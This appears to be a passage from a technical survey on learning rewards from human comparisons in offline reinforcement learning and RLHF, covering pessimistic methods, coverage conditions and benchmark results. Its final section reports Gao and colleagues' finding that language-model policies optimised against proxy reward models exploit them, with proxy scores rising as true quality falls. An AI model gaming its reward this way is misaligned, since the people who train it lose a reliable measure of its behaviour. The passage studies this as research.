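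Li and colleagues conclude that diverse data can hurt when good rewards are unavailable, because they give the agent more ways to behave badly while staying within the data. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) found that when the rewards were right, agents learning to schedule jobs benefited from recordings of random schedules, which show what happens after many different choices. This advantage shrank or reversed when the recordings were incomplete or the reward no longer matched the goal. Good reward estimates therefore help most when a lab has a broad, unsorted archive, and a lab with only expert recordings may not need any labels.

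## Pairwise comparisons where maximum likelihood picks the wrong action

Experiments on learned rewards are hard to interpret when the data alone can produce a good policy, but a mathematical counterexample avoids this difficulty. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) presents a four-action problem in which a policy that maximizes the fitted reward has a substantial expected loss, however many comparisons the dataset contains. A pessimistic policy can avoid the loss, but only with a suitable reference point.

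### What the fit gets right

The task is a single choice. The learner sees a state, such as a prompt to a language model, and picks an action, such as an answer. As in PDS, the reward is linear in $d$ known features, $r(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\theta^*$. The labels are $n$ comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model. Let $x_i$ be the feature vector of the first action in comparison $i$ minus that of the second, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the annotator preferred the first action and −1 otherwise. The maximum likelihood fit $\hat\theta$ makes the recorded preferences as probable as possible by maximising

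$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-y_i\,x_i^\top\theta}}$$

over weights that add up to zero and have length at most $B$. Leaving out a small ridge term, the fit satisfies the following with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\sqrt{(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top\Sigma\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*)}\;\le\;C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}},\qquad \Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_ix_i^\top$$

Here $C$ is a constant, and $\gamma$ depends on how large the rewards can be. The left side is the root-mean-square error of the predicted reward differences over the pairs in the dataset. This error shrinks as the number of comparisons grows, so the fit becomes accurate for the pairs that annotators compared often.

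A pair that makes up one ten-thousandth of the data hardly affects this average, even if its predicted reward difference is badly wrong. But a policy that picks the top-scoring action may depend on that difference.

### One misleading comparison

In the counterexample, the true weights are $(-1,\,0.1,\,0.9)$. The third feature is zero for every action, so its weight is there only to make the weights sum to zero. The data contain $n-1$ comparisons of actions 1 and 2, one comparison of actions 2 and 3, and none involving action 4, which is the best action.

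| Action | Features | True reward | Fitted reward if the single comparison misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.10 |

Actions 1 and 2 differ only in the second feature, so the many comparisons between them determine its weight precisely. The last column assumes this fitted weight is exactly right. Only the single comparison provides information about the first weight. Action 3 is truly better than action 2 by 1, but under the Bradley–Terry model the annotator still prefers action 2 with probability of about 27 per cent.

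If that happens, a larger first weight always makes the recorded preference more probable. The fit therefore increases this weight until the weight vector reaches its maximum length, $B=2$. The first weight is then about 1.36, although its true value is −1. The learner picks action 1, whose reward is 1.0 lower than that of action 4. More comparisons of actions 1 and 2 do not correct this error. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao prove that the expected suboptimality is at least 0.1 for every $n>1$, and in large samples it is about 0.27.

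The guarantee for the fit still holds. The first weight is wrong by 2.36, but this adds only $2.36/\sqrt n$ to the average error, or 0.024 with 10,000 comparisons.

### Scoring a policy by its worst plausible reward

The pessimistic version keeps the same fit but surrounds it with a confidence set:

$$\mathcal{C}=\Big\{\theta:\sqrt{(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top\Sigma\,(\theta-\hat\theta)}\le f\Big\}$$

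The radius $f$ is the error bound from the previous formula, so the set contains the true weights with probability at least $1-\delta$. As in PDS, the set is an ellipsoid, but its shape depends on which differences annotators compared. Each policy gets the lowest score that any weights in the set would give it:

$$\hat J(\pi)=\min_{\theta\in\mathcal{C}}\,(\bar\phi_\pi-v)^\top\theta=(\bar\phi_\pi-v)^\top\hat\theta-f\sqrt{(\bar\phi_\pi-v)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\bar\phi_\pi-v)}$$

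Here $\bar\phi_\pi$ is the average feature vector of the policy's actions, and $v$ is a fixed reference vector. The learner chooses the policy with the highest score.

For the counterexample, suppose that $v$ is the feature vector of action 3, $n$ is 10,000 and $f$ is $4/\sqrt n=0.04$, about two standard errors of the second weight. The penalty is about 4 for actions 1 and 2, because their difference from action 3 depends on the single comparison. Their scores fall to −2.54 and −2.64. The penalty for action 4 is only 0.04. No comparison includes action 4, but it differs from action 3 in the same way as action 1 differs from action 2, and the data contain 9,999 comparisons of actions 1 and 2. Action 4 scores 0.06 and action 3 scores 0, so the learner correctly picks action 4.

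With only 500 comparisons, the penalty for action 4 is 0.18, more than its fitted reward. The learner then picks action 3 and loses 0.1. The theorem's radius is much larger than the one in this example. If the theorem's unspecified constant $C$ is 1, action 4 overtakes action 3 only after more than 200,000 comparisons.

### Why the reference matters

Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so several sets of weights can explain the same preferences equally well. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) rules this out by assumption. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao address the problem in the penalty by subtracting $v$.

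In a small example, two actions have features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. The first feature is the same for both, so its weight adds the same amount to both rewards and can't be learned by comparing them. Without a reference, the penalty for the first action would be infinite, or arbitrarily large with a small ridge term. Subtracting the second action's features as the reference removes the shared feature, leaving only the difference that comparisons can measure.

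Subtracting $v$ leaves the ranking of policies under any given set of weights unchanged, but it can change which policy has the best worst case, because the minimum may fall on different weights for different policies. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao suggest, as a rule of thumb, using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference. In their counterexample, that vector belongs to action 2, which takes part in every comparison. The table shows the scores for both references after a misleading comparison, with $n=10{,}000$ and $f=0.04$ as before.

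| Action | True reward | Score relative to action 3 | Score relative to action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.9 | −2.54 | 0.06 |
| 2 | −1.0 | −2.64 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.00 | −5.36 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.06 | −5.26 |

With action 2 as the reference, the learner picks action 1 and loses 1.0 even when the single comparison comes out correctly. Its expected loss is therefore almost four times that of plain maximum likelihood. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the uncertainty about action 4 relative to action 2 is so large that the theorem's bound is vacuous.

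The difficulty is that only one comparison connects actions 1 and 2 with actions 3 and 4. A pessimistic learner gets no more information from that comparison than maximum likelihood does; it ignores the comparison and chooses from the pair that contains the reference. If the true weights were $(1,\,0.1,\,-1.1)$ instead, action 1 would be the best, with a reward of 1.1. A pessimistic learner with action 3 as its reference would still pick action 4 and lose 1.0 every time, while maximum likelihood would lose about 0.27 on average.

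The counterexample therefore proves that maximum likelihood can fail where pessimism succeeds, but not that pessimism is better on average over all problems with such data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* gives a related example in which the action with the best guaranteed return differs from the one with the smallest worst-case regret.

Staying close to the recorded actions would not help here either, since nearly all of them are one of the two worst. For neural networks, where the ellipsoid is not available, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao mention CQL and IQL as possible substitutes. Both favour recorded actions, so in this problem they would probably behave like a learner with the wrong reference.

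### The rate and its coverage condition

With probability at least $1-\delta$, and again without the ridge term, the pessimistic policy's suboptimality is at most

$$C'\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2n}}\;\sqrt{(\bar\phi_{\pi^*}-v)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\bar\phi_{\pi^*}-v)}$$

where $C'$ is another constant. If the second square root stays bounded as the dataset grows, the bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. This is the coverage condition. It requires the comparisons to cover the difference between the best policy and the reference, but not all other differences. In the counterexample, the second factor is almost exactly 1 with action 3 as the reference and about $\sqrt n$ with action 2.

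*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) expresses the same advantage in terms of how often the policy that produced the data gives each answer. If that policy gives the best answer to a prompt 10 per cent of the time, the coverage coefficient for pessimism is 1 divided by 0.1, or 10. Without pessimism, the coefficient depends on the rarest answer that could score highest under some candidate reward function. If that answer has a probability of 0.1 per cent, the coefficient is 1,000. The paper adds that pessimism is harder to implement.

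Zhu, Jordan and Jiao also prove that no method can improve on their rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case. However, that factor includes $1/\gamma$, which grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators almost always agree about options with very different rewards, so their choices show which option is better but little about how much better.

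A simulation of the counterexample used 10 to 500 comparisons, with 100 repetitions at each sample size. As the number of comparisons grew, the average error of the maximum likelihood fit shrank, but the policy based on it stayed poor. The pessimistic policy's suboptimality decreased. These results agree with the proof, but they do not show how often real preference data have such a weak link.

### Rankings and longer tasks

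Annotators can also rank $K$ items at once. The Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry, treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the annotator picks the best item, then the best of the rest, and so on. A learner can fit this model directly or split each ranking into $K(K-1)/2$ pairs and treat them as separate comparisons. OpenAI took the second approach for InstructGPT, a language model trained on human rankings.

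Zhu, Jordan and Jiao prove that both fits converge and that the direct one is more precise in large samples. In simulations with random features and rankings of four or nine items, the direct fit had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger with nine. A comparison is a ranking of two items, so the counterexample also applies to rankings, and pessimism is still needed even with the better fit.

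For tasks with many steps, the result depends on what the annotators compare. If they compare whole trajectories by total reward, the learner can replace an action's features with the sum of the features along the trajectory. When the dynamics are known, it can compute every policy's average features, and a similar guarantee follows. But the possible range of total rewards grows with the number of steps, so $1/\gamma$ grows exponentially by the same argument as before.

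If annotators instead compare single actions by their long-term value, the fit estimates the Q-function of the best policy. Pessimism requires a lower bound on the value of every candidate policy, which a confidence set for the best policy's Q-function does not provide. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao leave this case open.

### Adding a penalty for leaving a reference policy

A language model trained only to maximise a learned reward may lose much of the variety and quality of its earlier answers. In practice, developers therefore also penalise departures from the model they started with. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, include this penalty in the goal itself:

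$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[r^*(x,a)\big]-\eta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $a$ an answer and $\pi_0$ the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new answer probabilities are from those under $\pi_0$, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. For any reward $r$, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_0(a\mid x)\,e^{r(x,a)/\eta}$. If one answer's reward is 0.1 higher than another's and $\eta=0.1$, the ratio of their probabilities is about 2.7 times what it was under $\pi_0$.

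The KL penalty alone does not prevent the failure in the counterexample. Suppose $\pi_0$ picks each of the four actions equally often and $\eta=0.1$. After a misleading comparison, the best policy for the fitted reward with the KL penalty still picks action 1 or 2 almost every time. Xiong and colleagues therefore also make the reward pessimistic, in one of two ways.

The first applies a single penalty to the average features of the whole policy, as in the score $\hat J$ above. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ then satisfies

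$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;2f\sqrt{(\bar\phi_{\pi}-v)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\bar\phi_{\pi}-v)}$$

for every policy $\pi$ in the class, where $\Sigma$ now includes a ridge term. If $v$ is the average feature vector of some reference policy in that class and $\pi$ is the reference policy itself, the right side is zero. The learned policy is therefore at least as good as the reference under $J$, however poor the coverage. How useful this is depends on the reference. In the counterexample without a KL penalty, a learner that starts from action 2 and picks action 1 has improved by 0.1, but is still far from the best action.

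The second method subtracts an uncertainty term $\Gamma(x,a)$ from the reward of each answer separately. It is easier to use because developers can pass the lowered reward to standard training software. But, like the pointwise penalty in PDS, it is more pessimistic than the first method's single penalty. Suppose that a policy's answers to two equally common prompts differ from the reference by the feature vectors $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$. An error in the first weight raises one answer's reward and lowers the other's by the same amount, so the policy's average reward is certain. The first method therefore subtracts nothing, while the second penalises both answers.

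Xiong and colleagues also adapt the second method to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. For a preferred answer $a^w$ and a rejected answer $a^l$, the loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\eta\log\frac{\pi(a^w\mid x)}{\pi_0(a^w\mid x)}-\eta\log\frac{\pi(a^l\mid x)}{\pi_0(a^l\mid x)}+\Gamma(x,a^w)-\Gamma(x,a^l)\right)$$

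where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If the preferred answer is the more uncertain of the two, the difference between the last two terms is positive. The loss is then already lower, and training shifts less probability towards that answer. The team's experiments with language models tested ordinary DPO and several methods that generate new answers, but not this pessimistic version, so they provide no evidence about it.

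A later result questions whether pessimism is needed once the KL penalty is part of the goal. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that plain maximum likelihood comes within $\epsilon$ of the best value of $J$ if the number of comparisons is at least

$$\frac{6}{\eta}\,e^{2/\eta+1}\,C_0\,\frac{\log(N/\delta)}{\epsilon}$$

Here $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions, and $C_0$ measures how well the data cover pairs of answers from $\pi_0$. Halving $\epsilon$ doubles the number of comparisons needed, whereas it would quadruple that number under a bound that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$.

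The proof works because the KL penalty limits how far the policy can move from $\pi_0$. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\eta=1$, no candidate for the best policy makes an answer more than 2.7 times as likely as $\pi_0$ does. Data that cover $\pi_0$ therefore cover all the candidates reasonably well. At $\eta=0.1$, which Xiong and colleagues used in their experiments, the limit is about 22,000 times. The factor in front of $C_0$ rises from about 120 to about 80 billion, so the guarantee is very weak at that setting.

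The theorem also doesn't apply to the counterexample if $\pi_0$ picks all four actions, because action 4 never appears in the data, so $C_0$ is infinite. Wu and colleagues tested their approach only in simulations where the learner kept collecting new comparisons. Whether a KL penalty can replace pessimism in offline learning depends on how strong the penalty is and whether the comparisons cover the starting model's answers.

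### When the assumptions fail

All the guarantees for comparisons in this section assume that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model or a known alternative. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens if annotators compare distorted rewards. For example, a harsh judge might perceive a reward $r$ as $r^2$. This keeps the order of any two options but can bring their rewards closer together. Rewards of 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.04 and 0.01, and the probability of preferring the better option falls from about 52.5 to 50.7 per cent. Identifying the better option then takes roughly 11 times as many comparisons.

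Ji and colleagues also compare preferences with numerical ratings. If both have the same distortion, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the rating noise has a variance of at most 4, finding the better of two actions takes fewer ratings than comparisons. The theoretical advantage of preferences therefore comes from assuming that annotators compare options with less bias than they rate them, which may well be true but is an empirical question.

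Pessimism can also fail when the labels are ratings. If the noise in the ratings produces extreme values more often than a normal distribution would, a penalty based only on the noise's variance can be too small, and the learner's loss may stay constant however much data it has. The same could happen to any of the methods for numerical labels if their penalties assume milder noise than people produce.

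The other two assumptions, a linear reward and fixed features, fit neural networks poorly. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao suggest taking the features from a language model with its last layer removed. Developers usually keep training the rest of the network too, which changes the features and invalidates the ellipsoid. If the reward is not linear in the weights, the published error bound contains a term that depends on the reward's curvature and does not shrink with more comparisons. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, published three years later, still assumes a linear reward with known features.

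## Worst-case rewards from comparisons of whole trajectories

The pessimistic method for linear rewards needs an ellipsoid around the fitted weights, which is not available for a neural network. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) presents FREEHAND, a method that defines the confidence set by likelihood instead, so it works with any class of reward functions.

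The annotators compare two complete trajectories, so the learner has to infer which steps made one better than the other. If a robot carries a block well for 180 steps and then drops it, the label shows only that the attempt as a whole was worse. The theory also allows rewards that are not a sum over steps, such as a score for a finished text. The best action can then depend on all the earlier steps.

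### Keeping every plausible reward function

FREEHAND has three steps:

1. Fit a reward function $\hat r$ to the comparisons by maximum likelihood, using the Bradley–Terry model or another known formula for how rewards produce choices.
2. Keep every reward function in the class $\mathcal{G}$ whose log-likelihood $\ell(r)$ is at most a slack $\zeta$ below that of $\hat r$.
3. Choose the policy with the highest worst-case advantage over a reference policy $\mu$, where the worst case is over all the functions kept.

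In symbols, with $r(\tau)$ for the total reward of trajectory $\tau$,

$$\mathcal{R}=\big\{r\in\mathcal{G}:\ell(r)\ge\ell(\hat r)-\zeta\big\},\qquad \hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[r(\tau)]-\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}[r(\tau)]\Big)$$

The reference is needed for the same reason as in the linear case. Zhan and colleagues recommend using the policy that produced the data.

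For a finite class of $|\mathcal{G}|$ functions, a slack of $\ln(|\mathcal{G}|/\delta)$ is enough to keep the true function with probability at least $1-\delta$, because any given wrong function has at most a $1/k$ chance of making the recorded preferences at least $k$ times as probable as the true function does. For an infinite class, the number of functions needed to approximate the whole class replaces $|\mathcal{G}|$. With linear rewards, the logarithm of that number grows roughly in proportion to the number of features.

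### An example with three reward functions

Suppose a robot can grip a block slowly or fast, and each policy produces only one trajectory. Annotators preferred the slow grip to the reference policy in 25 of 40 comparisons. They compared the fast grip with the reference only three times and preferred the fast grip each time. The table shows three candidate reward functions, with the reward of the reference trajectory set to 0.

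| Reward function | Slow grip | Fast grip | Log-likelihood | Distance below the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 2.0 | −26.8 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | −1.0 | −30.4 | 3.6 |
| C | −0.5 | 1.0 | −32.4 | 5.6 |

The recorded preferences are about 35 times less probable under B than under A, and about 260 times less probable under C. The slack determines which functions count:

| Slack | Functions kept | Worst case, slow grip | Worst case, fast grip | Better policy |
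|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.5 | 2.0 | Fast |
| 4.1 | A, B | 0.5 | −1.0 | Slow |
| 6 | A, B, C | −0.5 | −1.0 | Slow, but worse than the reference |

With a slack of 1, the learner relies on three comparisons and picks the fast grip. For three reward functions and 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives a slack of $\ln(3/0.05)\approx4.1$, and the learner picks the slow grip. With a slack of 6, neither grip is certain to beat the reference policy, so the learner keeps that policy if allowed.

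The choice can also depend on a single label. If the fast grip had won a fourth comparison, B would be 4.7 below A. A slack of 4.1 would then exclude B, and the method would choose the fast grip.

### What the recorded trajectories must cover

The guarantee assumes that the class contains the true reward function $r^*$, that total rewards lie in a known range, and that annotators follow the assumed choice model. For a finite class and $N$ comparisons, the learned policy then satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

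$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;C\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{c\,\log(|\mathcal{G}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

for any target policy $\pi$, where $c$ is a constant. The factor $\kappa$, like $1/\gamma$ in the bound for linear rewards, grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it is about 5 when total rewards lie between 0 and 1, and about 22,000 when they lie between 0 and 10.

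The coverage coefficient $C$ compares a candidate's error on the target policy with its error on the recorded pairs. Writing $e(\tau)=r^*(\tau)-r(\tau)$ for the error,

$$C=\sup_{r\in\mathcal{G}}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[e(\tau)]-\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}[e(\tau)]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(e(\tau_0)-e(\tau_1))^2\big]}}$$

or 0 if this is negative. As in the linear case, the learned policy is at least as good as the reference, for which $C$ is 0.

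If the reference is the policy that produced the data, $C^2$ is at most the largest ratio between a trajectory's probability under the target policy and its probability in the data. This ratio can be very large. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two actions at each, the reference policy picks between them with equal probability, and the best policy always takes the first. The best policy is twice as likely as the reference to take the first action at any one step, but $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as likely to produce the trajectory with that action at every step.

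How much this matters depends on the reward class. If the total reward is a sum of rewards for each step, $C^2$ is only 10 in this example, because the random data contain each action in combination with many others. If the reward can be any function of the whole trajectory, $C^2$ is about 524,000. The number of comparisons needed is proportional to $C^2$, so knowing that rewards add up over steps reduces that number by a factor of more than 50,000.

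Even with additive rewards, covering each step separately is not enough. Zhan and colleagues prove this with a two-step example. Half of the recorded trajectories take action A and then action B, and the other half take B and then A. Under one reward function, A earns 1 at each step and B earns 0. Under another, B earns 1 and A earns 0.

Every recorded trajectory has a total reward of 1 under both functions, so each comparison is equally likely to favor either trajectory, and even unlimited comparisons can't identify the true function. Under either function, the best policy repeats the rewarded action and earns 2. Any policy's returns under the two functions add up to 2, so it falls at least 1 short of the best return under one of them. If the labels gave the reward of each step, a single trajectory would be enough to identify the true function.

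At each step, the data in this example cover both actions as well as the random data do in the 20-step example. But the two actions always occur together, so comparing whole trajectories cannot separate their rewards. A lab that plans to collect such comparisons therefore needs recordings that combine good and bad steps in different ways.

Zhan and colleagues avoid this problem when annotators compare single actions by their long-term value, the case that Zhu, Jordan and Jiao left open. They show that maximum likelihood is then enough, without pessimism, if the best action is usually better than the others by a clear margin. The data must cover the states that the best policy visits and all actions in those states. If the margin never falls below a fixed amount, halving the suboptimality takes about twice as many labels instead of four times as many. But annotators must judge each action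 by what would happen if the agent acted optimally afterwards, which can be hard to know.

### When the dynamics are unknown

The basic version of FREEHAND assumes known dynamics. When the dynamics are unknown, the learner also fits a model of the next state by maximum likelihood and keeps every model whose likelihood is close enough to the best. It then evaluates each policy under the worst combination of reward function and dynamics model.

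This adds a second term to the bound, which grows with the number of steps and the largest possible total reward. Unlike the reward term, it requires only per-step coverage, because the recordings show the outcome of every action. Comparing whole trajectories therefore makes it harder to learn the reward, but not the dynamics.

### Replacing the nested search

FREEHAND is hard to run because the worst reward function depends on the policy. With neural networks, finding it means training a reward model to score the policy as low as possible while keeping the likelihood above the limit. This search has to start again after every change to the policy, and unknown dynamics add another search.

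Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the limit with a penalty for low likelihood and alternating between small updates to the reward model and the policy. They do not test this version, which needs new trajectories from the current policy. An offline learner can get these only from a learned dynamics model.

In *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Kang and Oh develop a practical version called APPO. It first fits an ordinary reward model $\hat r$. It then alternates between improving the policy and finding a reward function $r$ that minimises

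$$J_r(\pi)-J_r(\mu)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau_0,\tau_1}\Big|\big(r(\tau_0)-r(\tau_1)\big)-\big(\hat r(\tau_0)-\hat r(\tau_1)\big)\Big|$$

The first two terms favour a reward $r$ that scores the policy low relative to the recorded behaviour. The last term keeps $r$ close to the fitted reward on pairs of recorded trajectories. These pairs need no labels, because the term only compares $r$ with the fitted reward.

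To avoid running the policy, APPO searches over Q-functions instead of rewards. Every Q-function implies a reward, which is the value of an action minus the expected value of the next state. The practical algorithm lowers the Q-values of the policy's actions relative to those of recorded actions, much as CQL does, and keeps the implied rewards close to the fitted ones.

This makes APPO, like FREEHAND, pessimistic about the reward. FREEHAND's set of plausible functions shrinks as labels accumulate, but $\lambda$ in APPO's theorem depends on trajectory coverage rather than the number of labels. APPO therefore allows the same departures from a reward fitted to 100 comparisons as from one fitted to 2,000. The theorem also requires $\lambda$ to exceed the trajectory ratio, which a lab would not normally know.

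APPO is easier to compute than FREEHAND, but its bound can require more unlabelled data. In the bounds for both methods, halving the suboptimality takes four times as many labelled pairs. It can also take 16 times as many unlabelled trajectories for APPO, compared with four times for FREEHAND.

Kang and Oh tested APPO on Meta-World datasets where training with random or constant rewards fails. They used 500 or 1,000 comparisons of 25-step segments, labelled according to the true reward. The table shows average success rates (%) over five training runs. "Plain" is IQL with an ordinary reward model, and the last column is IQL with true rewards.

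| Task | Plain, 500 | APPO, 500 | Plain, 1,000 | APPO, 1,000 | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button press | 10.1 | 53.5 | 8.5 | 59.0 | 88.3 |
| Button press behind wall | 0.3 | 64.3 | 0.5 | 63.0 | 56.3 |
| Box closing | 29.1 | 18.2 | 27.0 | 34.2 | 93.4 |
| Dial turning | 61.4 | 81.0 | 69.4 | 81.4 | 75.4 |
| Sweeping | 87.0 | 26.8 | 87.5 | 17.4 | 98.3 |
| Sweeping into hole | 28.4 | 24.1 | 26.0 | 18.2 | 78.8 |
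| Drawer opening | 98.0 | 87.7 | 98.4 | 98.6 | 100.0 |
| Lever pulling | 79.3 | 75.8 | 89.0 | 77.0 | 98.5 |
| Average | 49.2 | 53.9 | 50.8 | 56.1 | 86.1 |

APPO's average is about five points higher than the plain method's with either 500 or 1,000 comparisons, but this lead comes entirely from the two button tasks. On the other six, the plain method averaged 64 per cent with 500 comparisons and 66 with 1,000, while APPO averaged 52 and 54. This kind of pessimism can produce good results on a task where plain prediction fails, but on sweeping it lowered the score by about 60 to 70 points.

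Doubling the number of comparisons raised both averages by only about two points. Kang and Oh also varied the number from 100 to 2,000 and report that APPO with only 100 comparisons could beat training with true rewards. However, the agents with true rewards used IQL, which trains its policy differently, so APPO's advantage may come partly from its policy training. Running APPO with the true rewards would separate the effect of the policy training from that of the learned rewards.

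### Caution about the policy alone

Other practical methods do not lower uncertain rewards, so the caution has to come from policy training. The simplest is from *Optimal Reward Labeling*, where Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) give every step of a preferred trajectory a reward of 1 and every step of a rejected one −1, then run any offline algorithm on the labeled data. They prove that these labels maximize the likelihood of the recorded preferences if rewards must lie between −1 and 1 and no state-action pair appears in more than one trajectory.

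These are the most extreme rewards allowed, and a narrow win counts as much as a clear one. If a robot drops a block after 180 good steps and loses the comparison, all 180 steps get −1. When the same step appears in several trajectories, Xu and colleagues average its labels, so three wins and one loss give 0.5. Averaging can raise the labels of good steps from losing trajectories if the trajectories overlap enough, but trajectories in continuous control rarely repeat a state and action exactly. The base algorithm then has to generalise across similar steps.

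In tests on D4RL with preferences generated from the true rewards, the method often performed about as well as the same algorithm trained directly on those rewards. Xu and colleagues do not state how many comparisons they used, so the result does not show how many labels the method needs.

*In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) presents a method meant to limit the harm from wrongly assigned credit. Suppose one recorded trajectory goes through states 1, 3 and 5, a second goes through 2, 4 and 5, and a third goes from 1 through 4 to a worse end. If the reward model overestimates the reward for the step from 4 to 5, Q-learning may join the third trajectory's step from 1 to 4 with the second's step from 4 to 5, and choose that route even though the recorded route through 3 is better.

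Tu and colleagues' method, DTR, starts from a decision transformer, which imitates recorded trajectories with high predicted returns and is less prone to combining them. DTR gradually gives more weight to a Q-function during training, so that the policy can still improve on the recordings. It also trains three reward models, rescales each model's predictions and averages them. This average does not lower rewards where the models disagree. Their theorem assumes a pessimistic reward like FREEHAND's, but they did not use one in practice.

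The experiments used 2,000 human comparisons per dataset. Across nine D4RL datasets, DTR scored 82.9 on average, compared with 73.3 for IQL with a learned reward and 67.5 for a decision transformer alone. A version of DTR with a constant weight on the Q-function and no rescaling scored 78.3, so most of the improvement over the decision transformer came from adding the Q-function.

Li, Misra and colleagues showed in their survival-instinct experiments that offline reinforcement learning can produce good policies from some of these datasets with hardly any reward information. The table compares the scores on five datasets with the scores ATAC got in those experiments when trained with every reward set to zero.

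| Dataset | IQL, learned reward | DTR, learned reward | ATAC, zero rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 50.8 | 90.7 | 94.0 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 87.1 | 92.5 | 65.7 |
| Walker2d, medium | 78.4 | 86.6 | 76.6 |
| Halfcheetah, medium | 43.3 | 43.6 | 43.1 |
| Halfcheetah, medium-expert | 91.0 | 91.9 | 46.4 |

DTR's largest gain over IQL was on hopper's medium data, where ATAC did slightly better than DTR without any labels. On halfcheetah's medium-expert data, the learned reward probably mattered much more, but IQL used it almost as well as DTR. The comparison with ATAC is rough because the algorithms differ and Li and colleagues tuned ATAC with true returns.

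Tu and colleagues also report that, on the medium datasets for the three robots, DTR still performed well when they fitted the reward models to only part of the 2,000 comparisons. On two of these datasets, ATAC with zero rewards matched or nearly matched DTR with all 2,000 comparisons, so we can learn little from this test about how many labels DTR would need on a task where the reward matters.

Removing unlabelled data had a clearer effect. Training the policy only on the trajectories used in the comparisons lowered the average score from 82.9 to 73.4, and the score on hopper's medium-replay data from 92.5 to 49.0.

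## Penalising disagreement among reward models for language models

FREEHAND repeatedly searches for the worst-case reward function, which is too slow for a large language model. Researchers have instead mostly penalised disagreement within an ensemble of reward models, as PDS does for robots.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write answers that score highly on a reward model fitted to people's comparisons. The usual training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), changes the policy in many small steps. The language model can generate any number of new answers during training, and the dynamics are certain because each new word extends the text. Only the set of labels is fixed, so all the uncertainty is about the reward.

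With the usual KL penalty of strength $\beta$ for departing from the starting model $\pi_0$, the training reward for an answer $a$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$r(x,a)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}$$

If training has made an answer 20 times as likely and $\beta=0.1$, the penalty is $0.1 \ln 20 \approx 0.3$. The KL divergence is the average of this logarithm over the policy's own answers.

Best-of-$n$ sampling does not train the policy. It draws $n$ answers from the model and keeps the one with the highest score from the reward model. Its KL divergence from the starting model is at most $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which is 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000.

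### Optimising past the peak

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how reward exploitation develops as optimisation continues. Collecting human judgements at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and scored the policy's answers with the gold model.

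The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and its training data. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=a/(2b)$. If $a=1$ and $b=0.2$, the peak is at about 1,400 answers, and sampling more makes the result worse. Gao and colleagues proposed this curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

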